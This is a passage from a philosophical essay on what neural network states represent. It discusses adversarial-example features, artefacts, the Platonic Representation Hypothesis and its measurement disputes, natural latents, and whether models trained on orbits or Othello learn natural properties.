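| Altered photographs, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The invisible patterns must therefore carry information about what ordinary photographs show. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

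Some visible information may leak into the altered photographs when the labels are random, but Ilyas and colleagues report Gabriel Goh's finding that this leakage accounts for only a small amount of the accuracy. Leakage also can't explain the last row, where the visible features point to the wrong label. A more important limit is that some adversarial examples don't involve useful patterns at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights.

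### Artefacts and unfamiliar regularities

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) connects these results with Goodman's riddle. Quine's appeal to evolution gives us some reason to trust our inborn sense of similarity, but it doesn't show that properties outside that sense are bad for induction. The invisible patterns support successful predictions about new photographs, so by that standard they are projectible.

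A pattern can be predictive, however, without belonging to the things in the photograph. It may be an artefact, which Buckner distinguishes from both signal and noise. We can infer where a light source is from a lens flare, but the flare's look depends as much on the lens as on the light. Buckner used to cycle through a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably brought on a visual migraine. During that stay, the migraine's shimmering aura perfectly predicted being in the forest, but it was not a feature of the forest. By contrast, many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real markings in plumage that looks plain and dark to us.

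Suppose a state N in a dog classifier responds to one of the invisible patterns. If the pattern comes from a real regularity in dogs, such as the fine structure of their fur, N could represent that structure, a fairly natural property that we have no word for. It could also represent *dog*. When someone adds the pattern to a photograph of a cat, N misrepresents the cat on either interpretation, because the cat has neither property.

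If the pattern is an artefact of cameras or image compression, dogs have no such property for N to represent. N might still represent dogs through the artefact, as a photographer can use lens flare to locate the sun. Or it might represent only the pattern in the image, in which case its response to the altered photograph of the cat is correct. If N responds only because of a quirk in one network's weights, the cases that activate it may have nothing else in common. A naturalness requirement then rules out the collection of those cases as N's content, and N has no content unless its function gives it some.

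One of the two ways Buckner suggests to detect artefacts is to look for the same feature with different methods. Ilyas and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. They trained five types of network on photographs altered to mislead one particular network. That network's adversarial examples most often misled the types that had learned most from these photographs, which suggests that different networks learn similar patterns. But all the networks learned from the same collection of photographs, so the patterns could still be artefacts of how people took and stored the pictures.

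The other test is to change the feature and see whether anything else changes. Retouching a lens flare in a photograph, for example, doesn't change the sun's position. Buckner allows that this test may be too strict for some sciences, and adds that what counts as an artefact depends on our purpose, since a film director may add flares deliberately.

### Agreement between networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models represent data in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when one model handles images and another text. It suggests that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal reality. On this view, models increasingly agree both with each other and with the world. Readers may easily add a third claim, that the models agree with people. Some imagined cases show that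 some of these claims can be true while others are false.

| Case | Networks agree with one another | Networks agree with people | The property is natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sorters both follow green stickers | Yes | No | No |
| Language models class tomatoes as vegetables, as cooks do | Yes | Yes | Not in botany |
| Networks with ultraviolet cameras respond to markings that only birds can see | Yes | No | Yes |

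The main evidence for agreement between networks comes from comparing which items they treat as similar. Researchers take 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they list the ten others that a vision model treats as most similar. They then list the ten captions that a language model treats as most similar to that picture's caption, and count how many picture-caption pairs appear on both lists. By chance, the overlap would be 10 in 1,023, or about 1%. The actual overlap is higher for more capable language models.

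Other measures compare all the distances between items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that such scores can rise for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones have more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pairings of pictures and captions, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a common global measure and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap in neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to one another, but not on how far apart they are.

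Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can itself remove a global trend. For one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction after correction. So global convergence is still an open question.

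The evidence about neighbours also depends on scale. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reported that the overlap in neighbours collapses in much larger collections. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the method, because comparing ten neighbours among a million items is a far finer test than comparing ten among a thousand. When they increased the number of neighbours with the size of the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also found growing agreement on a global structure, the shortest set of links that joins all the items. But in the pairs Shi and colleagues examined, about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this result mostly repeats the local one.

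Even perfect agreement would not determine what the networks represent. Landau and Keren point out that it would leave the disjunction problem unsolved, and they doubt that we can assess content without considering what a model uses its states for.

The evidence on whether networks agree with people is mixed. Networks seem to share patterns that people can't see, and Pierucci and colleagues note that separately trained systems could converge on a distinction with no adequate human description. But Buckner describes a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at images designed to mislead networks, some of them apparently meaningless. People did better than chance on most of the images when asked to pick the label a machine would give.

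*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a test based on brain recordings. If larger and more capable models approach the structure of reality, and brains represent that structure too, these models should match brain activity more closely. A positive result would be direct evidence that the models agree with people, but it would support the claim about reality only if we had separate grounds for thinking that brains represent that structure correctly.

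### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions under which one learner's concepts are sure to translate into another's. A latent is a variable that a learner uses to explain what it observes, without observing the variable directly. A latent is natural with respect to two parts of the world if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
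- **Redundancy:** we can work out the latent from either part alone.

Suppose we have two large crates of tomatoes, filled at random from one harvest of an unknown variety. The variety's general traits, such as its usual weight, colour and acidity, are approximately a natural latent. We can estimate them from either crate, and once we know them, opening one crate tells us almost nothing more about the other. With only a few items, there may be no natural latent. A more informal essay, also called *Natural Latents*, uses three flips of a biased coin as an example. The flips are independent once we know the bias, but we can't work out the bias from a single flip.

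A crate of tomatoes packed in 2029 and a crate of lemons packed in 2030 both contain tomons, but we learn almost nothing about the second by opening the first, beyond what we know about fruit in general. The two crates share no informative latent specific to tomons, so checking for such a latent is one way to test for arbitrary disjunctions.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about both parts and whose latents both satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy, then Bob's latent determines it. Bob's latent must capture everything the two parts have in common, and this includes Alice's latent because it can be read from either part. Only a latent that satisfies redundancy has this guarantee, because Bob could use the entire contents of either part as his latent, and Alice's would then have to be recoverable from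 that part alone.

The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side she noted, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Anyone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side she noted.

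Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide the world into parts, and the division affects which latents are natural. If two pistons containing gas push against each other, they settle at the same pressure but may have different temperatures. Only pressure is then natural across the two pistons, while temperature is also natural across regions within one of them. The conditions for a natural latent also don't distinguish between latents that carry the same information. If everyone knows when a crate was packed and inspected, "grue or bleen" carries the same information as "green or blue", so natural latents don't solve Goodman's riddle.

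Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that keeps everything one part reveals about another, and systems with limited capacity benefit from small summaries. They offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem. They also cite work by Huh and colleagues as evidence of convergence, but later disputes over measurement have made that evidence harder to interpret.

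### Predicting orbits without learning forces

A more direct approach is to choose a property already known to be natural and test whether a network generalises in terms of it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets, then gave it a small amount of data on a new task, such as predicting the force on a planet. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to do this well. The network predicted orbits well, but its force predictions did not follow Newton's law.

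Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. Grouping boards this way is reasonable for a network whose only task is to predict the next move, but it ignores differences that matter later in the game.

Naturalness could favour the wrong content for a state in the orbit network, as with the sorter that follows stickers. If the state correlated with gravitational force during training, but the network didn't use the state when required to predict forces, that would be a good reason not to choose *force* as its content.
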